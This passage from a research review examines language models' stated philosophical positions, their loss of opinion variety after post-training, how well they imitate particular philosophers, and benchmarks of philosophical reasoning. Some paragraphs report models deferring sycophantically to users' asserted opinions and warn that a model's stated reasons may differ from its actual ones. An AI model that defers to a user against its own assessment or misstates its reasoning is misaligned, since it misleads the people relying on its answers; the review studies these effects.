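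The resemblance to effective altruists also depends on how people ask. In May 2026, *The AIs seem like EAs* scored answers from ten models and settings about where they would donate money. Eight ranked global health first, and six mentioned risks from AI. But many people who have never heard of effective altruism also support global health, and three of the ten answers showed no explicit sign of the movement. When another user wrote to Gemini as a parent who had just taken a son to hospital and wanted to do more for others, nothing in the replies resembled effective altruism.

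### Narrowing in long essays

Two models can choose the same side for different reasons, and a short answer may not reveal this, so *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays. The study uses 195 debates from a *New York Times* series, with 1,039 short essays by invited writers, and essays that five models from different companies wrote on the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments in a debate substantially overlapped.

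Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% among the models. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep the hygiene that prevents disease and give up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

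The models' supporting points were also more alike than people's. Among essays with the same main argument, 9.1% of the models' supporting points were unique, compared with 41.0% of people's. Models tended to repeat general, hedged points, while people more often used concrete ones. The models' main arguments were also less varied in longer essays from *Boston Review*, where 18.4% were unique, compared with 78.6% of people's.

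The comparison probably exaggerates how varied people's arguments are. Editors who invite several writers to a debate presumably look for people who will disagree, whereas each model received only the question. Still, the models' agreement is striking because they came from five different companies.

On yes-or-no questions, models took a strong position in 63.4% of essays and stayed neutral in 9.4%, while people took a strong position in 76.1% and stayed neutral in 7.2%. The typical model essay therefore has a definite thesis, but often a moderate one that few readers would object to. This is closer to a blended view than to a survey article that lists the options and recommends none.

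Kim and colleagues also asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. The share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. But a typical model covered only about half of the distinct arguments people had made, and many of its new arguments matched none of the writers' arguments. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. If philosophy is similar, models will readily list the standard objections to a theory but more often miss an objection that only one philosopher has raised.

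The narrowing may not be permanent. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of factual claims in 27 models' output on 155 topics. Variety had increased substantially over three years, although every model still produced less of it than a simple web search, and larger models produced less than smaller ones. However, a model could produce a wider range of facts and still draw the same conclusions from them.

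### What post-training changes

Nearly all the models in these surveys are assistants, and nobody seems to have published a survey of base models on the PhilPapers questions. The best evidence on what each stage of training contributes comes from studies of models' opinions on other subjects.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* comes closest to philosophy. The researchers gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, where "alive" means animate and intentional rather than mechanical. The base model's scores for good, safe and alive were within the human range. The post-trained model's scores on all three were significantly lower, below the human range and close to those of eight other assistants. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that post-training can move a model's stated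 view of the world away from the typical person's.

A simple calculation shows how post-training could turn a divided base model into a nearly unanimous assistant. One common method increases the average reward for a model's answers while penalising departures from the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the best possible result as

π(y | x) ∝ π<sub>base</sub>(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

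Here π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a base model chooses one box 44.4% of the time, and raters slightly prefer one-boxing answers, by 0.1 on the reward scale.

| β | Chance that the trained model takes one box |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 44.4% |
| 10 | 68.5% |
| 30 | 94.1% |
| 50 | 99.2% |

The raters need not have any view about decision theory. A slight preference for answers that sound cooperative would be enough.

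Dierking and colleagues trained copies of three models on six differences in cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism, with some copies trained toward one side and some toward the other. The training used questions about everyday decisions. The models soon chose the side they were trained toward on nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of the training.

With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when prompted to, mainly because they could no longer tell which answer expressed the other view. It was rare for them to recognise that answer and still refuse to give it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability without greatly changing the default view.

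Real post-training has many aims, so this experiment doesn't measure what has happened to any commercial chatbot. But it shows that rewarding one view can damage a model's understanding of rival views. A company that trained a model to favour consequentialism could end up with one that no longer understands deontologists very well.

A model may also estimate accurately how opinion divides without reproducing that division in its own answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 survey questions about economics. In one task, the models answered many times as individual respondents, and in the other they estimated the share of people who would choose each option. The table gives the average error, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to match the real survey.

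| Model | Answering as respondents: base | Answering as respondents: post-trained | Estimating the split: base | Estimating the split: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models' answers were much closer to the real spread of opinion, though not very close. Assuming all options were equally popular would have given an error of 0.271. The post-trained models' answers varied far less, even at a temperature of 1.5, but two of the three models estimated the split among philosophers better than their base models did. So a chatbot that always takes one box in Newcomb's problem might still estimate fairly accurately how philosophers divide on it.

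Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through the training stages of OLMo 3, whose developers publish a version of the model from each stage. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The figures below are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

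| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The biggest losses of variety came from training the models to imitate example answers. The Think version's examples all came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct version's came from a broader range of sources. On prompts about contested values, the Think version lost 78% of the base model's variety. Its answers still contradicted one another across samples, so they may have become more alike in wording and subject than in the positions they took.

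This is one way models from different companies could come to agree. DeepSeek-R1 took one box in both 2025 surveys, so a developer who trains a new model on its answers might pass that choice on. Several companies could do this without intending to teach decision theory.

Post-training can push models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that it made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more willing to put a person's preferences above cultural norms, while it moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward the norms. The direction is more consistent on political questions, where Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) report that seven prominent models lean liberal and that fine-tuning generally strengthens the lean. If companies' methods often push models in different directions, unanimity on Newcomb's problem more likely comes from something the models share, such as their pretraining text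 or one another's outputs.

Developers also directly affect some of the philosophical answers models give. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) found that safety training makes models attribute less of a mind to themselves and to other non-human things. When the researchers removed the effect of this training, the models' answers to a general survey of attitudes moved closer to people's. A chatbot's statement that it isn't conscious is therefore poor evidence of what pretraining taught it about the mind, even if most philosophers agree with the statement.

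The concepts behind moral opinions seem to come mostly from pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the internal states of base and post-trained models and found that the base models already represented five kinds of moral concern separately. Post-training rearranged these representations in ways that varied between model families. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies a range of moral outlooks and post-training influences which one a model expresses.

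Researchers could run a direct test on philosophy with OLMo 3 by giving Newcomb's problem to the base model and to the version from each later training stage. If the base model already took one box most of the time, its pretraining text would be the likely source. If the base model's answers divided roughly as philosophers' do and the later versions were unanimous, researchers could easily find the stage that caused the change.

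### What a stated position is worth

Many of these surveys made models choose a position, while philosophers could skip questions or give other answers. On Newcomb's problem, nearly a third of philosophers gave an answer other than one-boxing or two-boxing. When Mistral Small said that it had no beliefs or preferences, the user told it to choose. Qwen3-Max gave its personal answers once and declined when asked again. Some of the models' apparent agreement may therefore come from removing the option to be undecided.

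The format of a question also affects how models answer. Models may favour an answer because of its position in a list, which is one reason Grief-Albert and colleagues let theirs reply in free text. Dierking and colleagues found that some models that no longer picked a view in multiple-choice questions could still argue for it in their own words. Models' choice of boxes has been stable across several phrasings, but their confidence in it changes with small differences in the prompt.

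Comparing base models with assistants is harder still, because a base model has no set format for conversation. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their moral judgments, gave the same plain text to the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 3. A check showed that this format gave inaccurate results for the post-trained model, so the researchers withdrew the comparison and reported the base model's figure only as a description. A PhilPapers survey of base models would have the same difficulty. It would also need to ask each question in varied contexts, since a base model should imitate different authors when the question is written like a journal article than when it is written like a forum post.

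A model may also abandon its stated position during a conversation. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that Claude sometimes gave up one-third in Sleeping Beauty after the user showed it a series of posts defending another answer and discussed the reasoning with it step by step. Claude then held the new view with only 55% confidence. It could have been responding sensibly to a good argument or deferring to the user.

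There is evidence that models can defer to an opinion without being given an argument for it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the components of Llama 3.1 8B through which a stated opinion influences its answer. The base model already had these components, and they responded even when the prompt just asserted a wrong answer as fact. In the post-trained model, the ten strongest had more than twice as much effect, while the components that retrieve the right answer had hardly changed. On factual questions, researchers can distinguish persuasion from deference by asserting something false. In philosophy, they would have to give the model good and bad arguments for the same conclusion and test whether the good ones change its position more.

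The survey's results may also be in the training data. Greyson Jenkins, for instance, has published them in a machine-readable file. A model that had memorised the figures could imitate philosophers' answers without understanding the arguments. Memorisation can't explain why models take one box, however, because more of the surveyed philosophers favour taking two. Posts saying that every major model takes one box could have more influence on future models. A new model that learns from such posts how AI assistants answer Newcomb's problem may give the same answer only because it is playing an AI assistant.

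## How well models speak for particular philosophers and schools

A chatbot that takes one box whenever a user asks for its own view may still be able to answer as a committed two-boxer would. If a model has learned a distribution over schools, it should be able to speak for any of them on request, and for a particular philosopher given enough information about that person. Researchers have tested this by having models answer surveys as real philosophers and comparing the results with the philosophers' own answers.

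### Seven models answering as 277 philosophers

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) asked language models to answer the 100 PhilPapers questions as each of 277 professional philosophers with profiles on the website PhilPeople. They told each model where the philosopher worked, where and when that person had earned a PhD, and the person's areas of specialisation and interest.

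They scored "reject" as 0, "agnostic" as 0.5 and "accept" as 1, with "lean" answers in between. For each question, they calculated the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean answer. They also measured how strongly each item in the profiles correlated with each position, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Who answered | Average variance per question | Strongest link between profile and position |
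|---|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.028 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |

In the full PhilPapers Survey of 1,785 philosophers, the strongest correlation was only 0.29. Small samples tend to produce stronger correlations by chance, which probably explains the 0.57.

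Shi and Haupt conclude that models create an artificial consensus. On ten questions, Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher it spoke for. The models' answers varied less than people's however the answers are coded, but the size of the gap depends on the coding. Shi and Haupt's project page gives variances of 0.071 for people and 0.020 to 0.040 for models.

### Why accurate guesses vary less than people

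The models ran at temperature 0, so each gave its single best guess for a profile. But a profile doesn't determine a philosopher's opinions, and two people with the same training and specialities can disagree about almost anything. By the law of total variance,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

where Y is the answer and X is the profile. The first term is the disagreement among people who share a profile. The second is the variation between the average answers for different profiles. A predictor that gives the correct average for every profile reproduces only the second term, so its answers vary less than people's.

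Suppose each philosopher has one of two equally common profiles and either accepts a view (1) or rejects it (0). In one case, 90% of philosophers with the first profile and 60% of those with the second accept the view. In the other case, 60% and 40% do. The table gives the variance of the real answers and of the outputs of three predictors that are given these exact percentages.

| | 90% and 60% accept | 60% and 40% accept |
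|---|---|---|
| Real philosophers | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| Predictor gives the average for each profile | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| Predictor gives the likeliest answer for each profile | 0 | 0.250 |
| Predictor samples answers at the true rates | 0.188 | 0.250 |

In the first case, "accept" is the most likely answer for both profiles, so a predictor that gives the most likely answer would give it for everybody, even with perfect knowledge of the disagreement. The law applies to average scores, whereas this predictor's answers can vary as much as people's do if the most likely answer differs between profiles, as in the second case.

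Cautious answers also reduce variance. If everyone who would have accepted or rejected a view only leans toward accepting or rejecting it, the variance around the midpoint falls to a quarter of its original value. "Lean toward" made up 54.5% of Qwen's answers, and "agnostic" made up 53.9% of Mistral's.

So low variance doesn't show that the models fail to represent how much philosophers disagree. Their answers may even vary too much. If profiles explained a fifth of the variance in real philosophers' answers, the correct average scores would have a variance of about 0.012, less than half of GPT-5.1's.

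### Whether a higher temperature would help

An obvious remedy, raising the temperature and drawing many answers for each profile, can still produce identical answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this on surveys of American public opinion. They gave GPT-4o a description of a person's race, sex, age, education, income and party, then asked it the same question 50 times at temperature 1. For 57% of the combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer all 50 times. One person might well answer that consistently, but each description fits many people who disagree with one another.

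GPT-4o had the same difficulty even when the prompt stated the right distribution. When Jang and colleagues told it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A in all 200 attempts, though it gave the correct percentages when asked to describe the distribution. On the opinion surveys, the average error was 0.46 when they pooled its answers for 100 descriptions and 0.22 when they asked it once for the percentages. The error is the share of probability that would have to move to match the real results.

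Post-training seems to make sampling less accurate. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the post-trained version did worse than its base model, though the base models weren't reliable either. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average error rose from 0.20 to 0.54.

Shi and Haupt would therefore probably have found too little variety even at temperature 1, at least with GPT-4o. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) also found that when eight post-trained models played many different people, none matched the human range. In the Qwen3 family, larger models exaggerated personality traits more than smaller ones.

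These results show that chatbots are poor at producing a varied population, but the distribution hypothesis is also about what a model has learned. A fairer test would have the model state how likely each answer is for a given profile, then compare those probabilities with real philosophers' answers using a proper scoring rule. A model could pass this test and still give the same answer every time a user asked it to play a Kantian.

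### Stereotypes about specialists

Either stereotyping or predicting each person's most likely answer could produce the strong links between profiles and positions, since both exaggerate correlations. In the 60/40 example, the real correlation between profile and answer is 0.2. A predictor that always gives the most likely answer would predict that everyone with one profile accepts the view and everyone with the other rejects it, so the correlation in its predictions would be 1.

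In the full survey, for example, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorse theism, compared with 17.0% of other philosophers. If 3.5% of philosophers were specialists, the correlation between specializing in the field and endorsing theism would be about 0.28. Someone who knew these rates and guessed each philosopher's more likely view would label every specialist a theist and everyone else a non-theist, which gives a correlation of 1. GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.88 is therefore no evidence that it has inaccurate information about philosophers of religion.

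GPT-5.1's strongest link, at 0.93, is harder to defend. It is between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view of personal identity, roughly that a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. Shi and Haupt report that the full survey shows no significant link between the two. Yet four of the models had specialists holding the view more often than others, by about 43 percentage points on average. An accurate predictor would separate the two groups this way only if the specialists' most likely answer really were different.

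The models may be relying on the similarity between the words "biology" and "biological". They also strongly associated logicians with logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic, with correlations of 0.89 in GPT-5.1 and 0.82 in Claude. But a shared word can't explain why Qwen associated an interest in the philosophy of physical science with political libertarianism (correlation 0.64).

Other links in the models' answers exaggerate a real tendency. Specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason in the full survey, but 69 points more likely in the models' answers. Guessing each philosopher's most likely view could by itself produce much of that difference. The gap was only 1.9 points in the sample of 277, but that sample contained fewer than five specialists for the links that Shi and Haupt examined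 most closely. One or two people could change such a figure completely, so the full survey is much better evidence.

The models don't exaggerate links overall. The links averaged between 0.077 and 0.091 in the models and 0.099 in the human sample. But each question had only about 53 human answers, and chance alone would produce an average of roughly 0.11 in a sample that small.

The models' guesses were most accurate in the philosophy of science, with a typical error of 0.19, and least accurate in the philosophy of religion, with a typical error of 0.37. On arguments for theism, the philosophers' answers had a variance of 0.17, so predicting the average answer for every philosopher would produce a typical error of √0.17 ≈ 0.41. The models' typical error was 0.45, so they did worse than that if Shi and Haupt coded the answers the same way in both calculations.

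The models differed widely in accuracy. On religion, Claude's typical error was 0.19, while Llama's was 0.69. Llama would have done better by answering "agnostic" every time, because that answer can't be wrong by more than 0.5. This seems to be the clearest evidence in the study that some models don't know what particular philosophers think, since neither temperature 0 nor a lack of variety can explain an error that large.

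### How one opinion goes with another

Speaking for a school also requires knowing which opinions go together. In the human sample, physicalism correlated with atheism at about 0.52. Shi and Haupt looked for larger patterns with principal component analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers tend to vary together.

The main pattern in people's answers connected questions from different areas, including whether there are true contradictions, how much progress philosophy makes and whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer. GPT-4o's main pattern mostly concerned the mind, while Claude's combined questions about consciousness with arguments for God. Six patterns accounted for 22.4% of the variation among people and 28% to 34% among the models' answers. Shi and Haupt also compared the correlations between pairs of questions in the human data with those in each model's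 answers. Claude's were the closest match, at only 0.156.

Low variance doesn't explain this mismatch, because correlations don't depend on how widely answers are spread. Missing data might. The philosophers had answered only 19.1% of the questions, or about 19 each. If these answers were spread evenly, only about ten philosophers would have answered both questions in a typical pair:

277 × 0.191² ≈ 10

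A correlation based on ten people is typically off by about 0.33. Suppose the true correlations between questions vary by about 0.1. Even a model that reproduced them exactly would then match the measured ones at only

0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.29

The real overlap may well be larger, since some philosophers answer many more questions than others. The human patterns are also uncertain, so some of the apparent mismatch could be noise.

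The models were also missing many answers, from 30% for Mistral to 64% for Claude. Shi and Haupt attribute this to refusals and unreadable replies, but they also report that they could read all of GPT-5.1's replies, even though about half of its answers are missing. They suggest repeating the analysis with individual answers from the official survey, which would remove much of this uncertainty.

### Training a model on philosophers' answers

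Shi and Haupt also fine-tuned Llama on 3,434 answers by 226 philosophers from the 2009 survey. They used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer each philosopher's real answer to the opposite one.

Afterwards, the overall strength of the correlations between questions was closer to that in the human sample, and the measured difference fell by 60%. But the model's variance also fell, from 0.042 to 0.028, and the model gave the same answer for every philosopher on 15 questions. It had also learned little more about which opinions go together, as the match between individual pairs of questions rose only from 0.064 to 0.083.

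The effect on variety differed between questions. The model's answers about functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do, became much more varied, while its answers about the theory that conscious states are brain states became identical. Shi and Haupt think there may have been too little training data, or that the method may teach a model to look for one correct answer.

Preference training doesn't always reduce the variety of a model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that it slightly increased variety on some mathematics and programming tasks. Developers could also train for variety directly. Dierking and colleagues propose specifying how often each view should appear, then improving the model's answers in other ways while keeping the mix of views close to that target. In their experiments, this moved a model's answers on one cultural value closer to the target while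 increasing its reward on another.

With this method, a developer could make a chatbot take two boxes as often as philosophers do, but the chatbot could still give poor reasons for doing so.

### Physicists and philosophers of science

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion using an older model. They started from a survey by Henne and colleagues in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (exactly right). Most of the statements concerned scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it is, including things nobody can see. Its main rival in the survey was instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction.

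GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the same statements as each participant. For physicists, the prompt gave their field, years of experience and type of research. For philosophers, it gave their stated position in the debate, such as structural realism. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo before Henne and colleagues published their survey, so the model could not have memorised the results.

| | Physicists | Philosophers of science |
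|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the mean human and model ratings | 8.4 points | 8.9 points |
| Smallest gap | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Largest gap | 24.6 | 21.4 |
| How much smaller the model's standard deviation was | 14.7 | 12.2 |

The smallest gap for physicists was on "Electrons exist". The largest was on the claim that general relativity is a tool for making predictions and building things like GPS, not a revelation of nature's underlying order. More recent models did no better, with average gaps for physicists of 8.6 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for GPT-5-nano.

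Matching the average is a weak test of whether a model can speak for individuals. If half the physicists rated a statement 10 and the other half rated it 90, a model that always answered 50 would match the average perfectly without matching anyone. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera found a similar mismatch between people's ratings, which covered the whole scale or bunched near one end, and the model's ratings, which formed a bell curve. They acknowledge that the match for individuals can be limited.

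This looks more like an averaged position than a distribution over schools, but the rating scale may be partly responsible. A scale from 0 to 100 lets a model answer somewhere between the schools' positions, which it couldn't do if it had to choose one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

The average gap was no smaller for philosophers than for physicists, even though knowing a philosopher's school should have made the task easier. The largest gap for philosophers was on the statement meant to express structural realism, the view that theories can describe the world's mathematical structure but not what it is made of. The model reproduced physicists' tendency to be more realist than philosophers, but with a difference of 2.3 points instead of 4.3.

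Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found the model's opinions more coherent than people's, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers on a 50-point scale. They write that if coherence measures the strength of a philosophical position, one might provocatively call machines better philosophers than humans. Their score is a poor measure of philosophical strength because it rises as a respondent's ratings become more uniform. Somebody who answered 50 to every statement would get the maximum, while a philosopher who believes in electrons but doubts that general relativity is true would lose points, although some philosophers defend that combination.

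### An imitation of Daniel Dennett

A model can choose answers on a philosopher's behalf more easily than it can write as that philosopher. In March 2022, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will (*Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, 2023). They put ten questions to Dennett and then to the model, taking four of the model's answers to each question without selecting for quality. Participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

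| Participants | Correct |
|---|---|
| 25 experts on Dennett's work | 51% |
| 302 readers of a philosophy blog | 48% |
| 98 other people, mostly unfamiliar with Dennett | 24% |
| Expected from guessing | 20% |

The researchers expected the experts to score at least 80%. Experts would score about 51% if they recognised Dennett's answer 39% of the time and guessed otherwise, since 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51.

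They did best on questions about David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Some of this success had little to do with philosophy, because Dennett had called the two philosophers "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model nearly always used their surnames.

On two questions, the experts preferred one of the model's answers to Dennett's. Asked whether a robot could have beliefs, Dennett wrote that today's smart machines have none because they are not autonomous agents. Five of the 25 experts chose this answer, while 11 chose the model's answer that some robots already have beliefs. Dennett's answer seemed to conflict with some of his early work, and he later wished he had added that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort. On free will, 11 experts chose one of the model's answers that distinguished between types of freedom, a standard point among compatibilists like Dennett.

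An imitation can seem more authentic than the author if it repeats what experts expect the author to think. This is a success for the model, but it also shows a weakness in tests of resemblance, because a real philosopher sometimes says something surprising and scores lower for it.

The model's opinions were less reliable than its style. In one answer, it wrote that chimpanzees are very unlikely to suffer and compared treating them well to treating a stone well. The experts rated this answer 1.20 on a scale from 1 (not at all like what Dennett might say) to 5 (exactly like it). On average, they rated Dennett's own answers 3.73 and the model's 2.34. Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that even the worst answers resembled what some philosopher might say, though not Dennett. We would expect this if the model had learned from many authors and fine-tuning had only partly shifted it toward Dennett.

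A plagiarism checker found no passages in the model's answers similar to the training text, and nearly all the matching strings of six or more words were stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question". This suggests the model wasn't simply copying, though its ideas may not have been new. The answers were between 37 and 146 words long, too short for much argument, and the experts couldn't ask follow-up questions. Schwitzgebel and colleagues assume that the experts would have reliably identified the model in a proper conversation.

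GPT-3 is far behind the models of 2026, so these percentages are weak evidence of how convincing an imitation could be today. A stronger test would also need to separate a philosopher's reasoning from their writing style. Researchers could train a model only on what a philosopher wrote before a certain date, then ask it to answer an objection that the philosopher first addressed later. Someone would paraphrase both replies in plain prose, so that experts couldn't recognise the philosopher by nicknames or favourite phrases. The experts would then judge whether the model had reached the philosopher's conclusion for the same reasons. A model that had learned only the philosopher's published positions would tend to repeat an old reply, even to an objection designed to defeat that reply.

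## How well models do and judge philosophical work

Philosophy tests are hard to mark without taking sides. If an examiner counts one-boxing as the right answer to Newcomb's problem, the score measures agreement with the examiner, and any two-boxer can dismiss it. If the examiner accepts both, the question measures nothing. Researchers have therefore looked for questions that rival schools would answer the same way.

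### Questions that one-boxers and two-boxers answer alike

People on different sides of Newcomb's problem still agree on much of it. For example, a causal decision theorist can check, without accepting evidential decision theory, that it recommends taking both boxes if the opaque box can hold only $1,001 and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld used agreement of this kind to build DTBench, a multiple-choice test about agents who face accurate predictors or copies of themselves. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the test has 537 questions, most of which Oesterheld wrote from scratch. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked. The other 130 concern a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box, and don't count toward the score. For those, the testers record how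 often the answers match evidential decision theory.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly. Random guessing would score 40%.

A score that high on mostly new questions is good evidence of skill, because recall of published solutions can't easily explain it. But the model need not have learned that skill from philosophers. Once a question specifies a theory and a situation, the answer follows by logic and arithmetic, and developers can train models in both with automatic rewards. The model may need little from the philosophical literature except the definitions of the theories.

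### Whether better reasoners take one box

Separating the two sets of questions also lets researchers check whether skill goes with a particular attitude. According to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, Oesterheld and colleagues found in December 2024 that models with better scores on the capability questions were more likely to take one box. One-boxing also went with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

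A one-boxer might argue that this supports their view because better reasoners are more often right. But the same argument applied to people supports two-boxing, since decision theorists, who presumably understand the problem best, prefer it by a much wider margin than other philosophers do. In both cases, the skilled group may differ from the others in something besides skill. For example, more capable models may have been trained on more forum posts that defend one-boxing, or had more post-training.

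Changing one model's training gives clearer evidence than comparing different models. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that reinforcement learning moved Kimi K2.6 toward causal decision theory. The training may also have made the model slightly more dismissive of LessWrong. When told that LessWrong members typically endorse one-boxing, it called them "wannabe rationalists". The researchers say this second effect doesn't seem to generalise.

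The shift in Kimi's attitude is an effect of post-training. A reward contains no argument for causal decision theory, so the shift gives us no reason to think the new attitude is better supported than the old one. The model's own explanation would not help much either, because, as *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warns, a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

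DTBench covers a small, nearly mathematical part of philosophy. To cover more, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) had experts rate individual arguments for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They observe that philosophers have settled few large debates, but that both sides often agree on which arguments are important.

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it gives no clear guidance when utilities are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that this objection is solid, that it is less central than one based on trolley cases, and that it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her theory to finite cases.

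The dataset, LMCA, consists of short texts that defend a position and critiques of those texts. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as centrality, strength, correctness and clarity, and give it an overall rating. In one text, the writer claims to derive an "ought" from purely descriptive premises, which many philosophers think impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline, and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. It follows that Bertie has the duty.

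| Critique | Three experts' overall ratings |
|---|---|
| The first premise already contains an "ought" | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 |
| The second premise is partly a claim about what people ought to do | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The first critique fails because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The second succeeds because, if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do.

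Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness, and described the supposed error as a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. It seems to have recalled a standard objection to arguments of this kind without checking whether it applied. A model that had learned only a distribution over schools would make the same mistake. But when the researchers put rated examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these errors, so they had some ability they did not use by default.

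By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. The experts don't agree perfectly, so even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85.

LMCA makes up most of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which also includes DTBench and a consistency test called ACCoRD. For ACCoRD, researchers get probabilities or preferences from separate runs of the same model and check whether they are consistent. For example, the model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone.

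| Component | Weight | What it measures | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Agreement with experts about the quality of arguments | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Consistency of probabilities and preferences | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Correct answers about decision theory | 100 |

The ceiling for the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Even with perfect scores on the two smaller tests, it would have needed an LMCA score of at least (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56 to reach that total, so its ratings correlate with the experts' at 0.56 or better. Cooper and colleagues say the best models remain well below 0.85. Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely expects LMCA scores to start levelling off near the ceiling in about August 2027.

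### What could produce a good score

LMCA is the most direct test so far of whether models can tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones. The results favour the latent skill hypothesis but don't establish it, because a model could do fairly well by judging style. Models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version, and Cooper and colleagues warn that these were disproportionately weak, while their own long critiques were almost always strong.

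An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose model-written critiques have an average rating of 0.2 and human-written ones 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. The gap between the groups accounts for half of the total variance. A judge that could tell only whether a model or a human wrote each critique would correlate with the experts' ratings at √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The researchers did make the test harder for such a judge by adding model-written critiques that their best automated judges had disagreed about or wrongly rated highly.

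The taste of a single philosophical school could also influence the ratings. Emery Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, rated nearly every argument, and some of her colleagues rated part of the set. For a validation set of about 50 arguments, four to six people each rated the arguments independently and then spent seven or eight hours in discussion. They agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them, but close colleagues may share philosophical habits. Rating arguments reduces the need to take sides but doesn't remove it. A committed consequentialist, for example, would probably give Bob's trolley objection a low rating for strength, and a follower of Derrida might reject the rubric altogether.

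Consistency doesn't depend on a philosophical school, but a model can be consistent and wrong. A perfectly consistent dogmatist would score 100 on ACCoRD. Cooper and colleagues claim only that inconsistency is a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning on the questions concerned.

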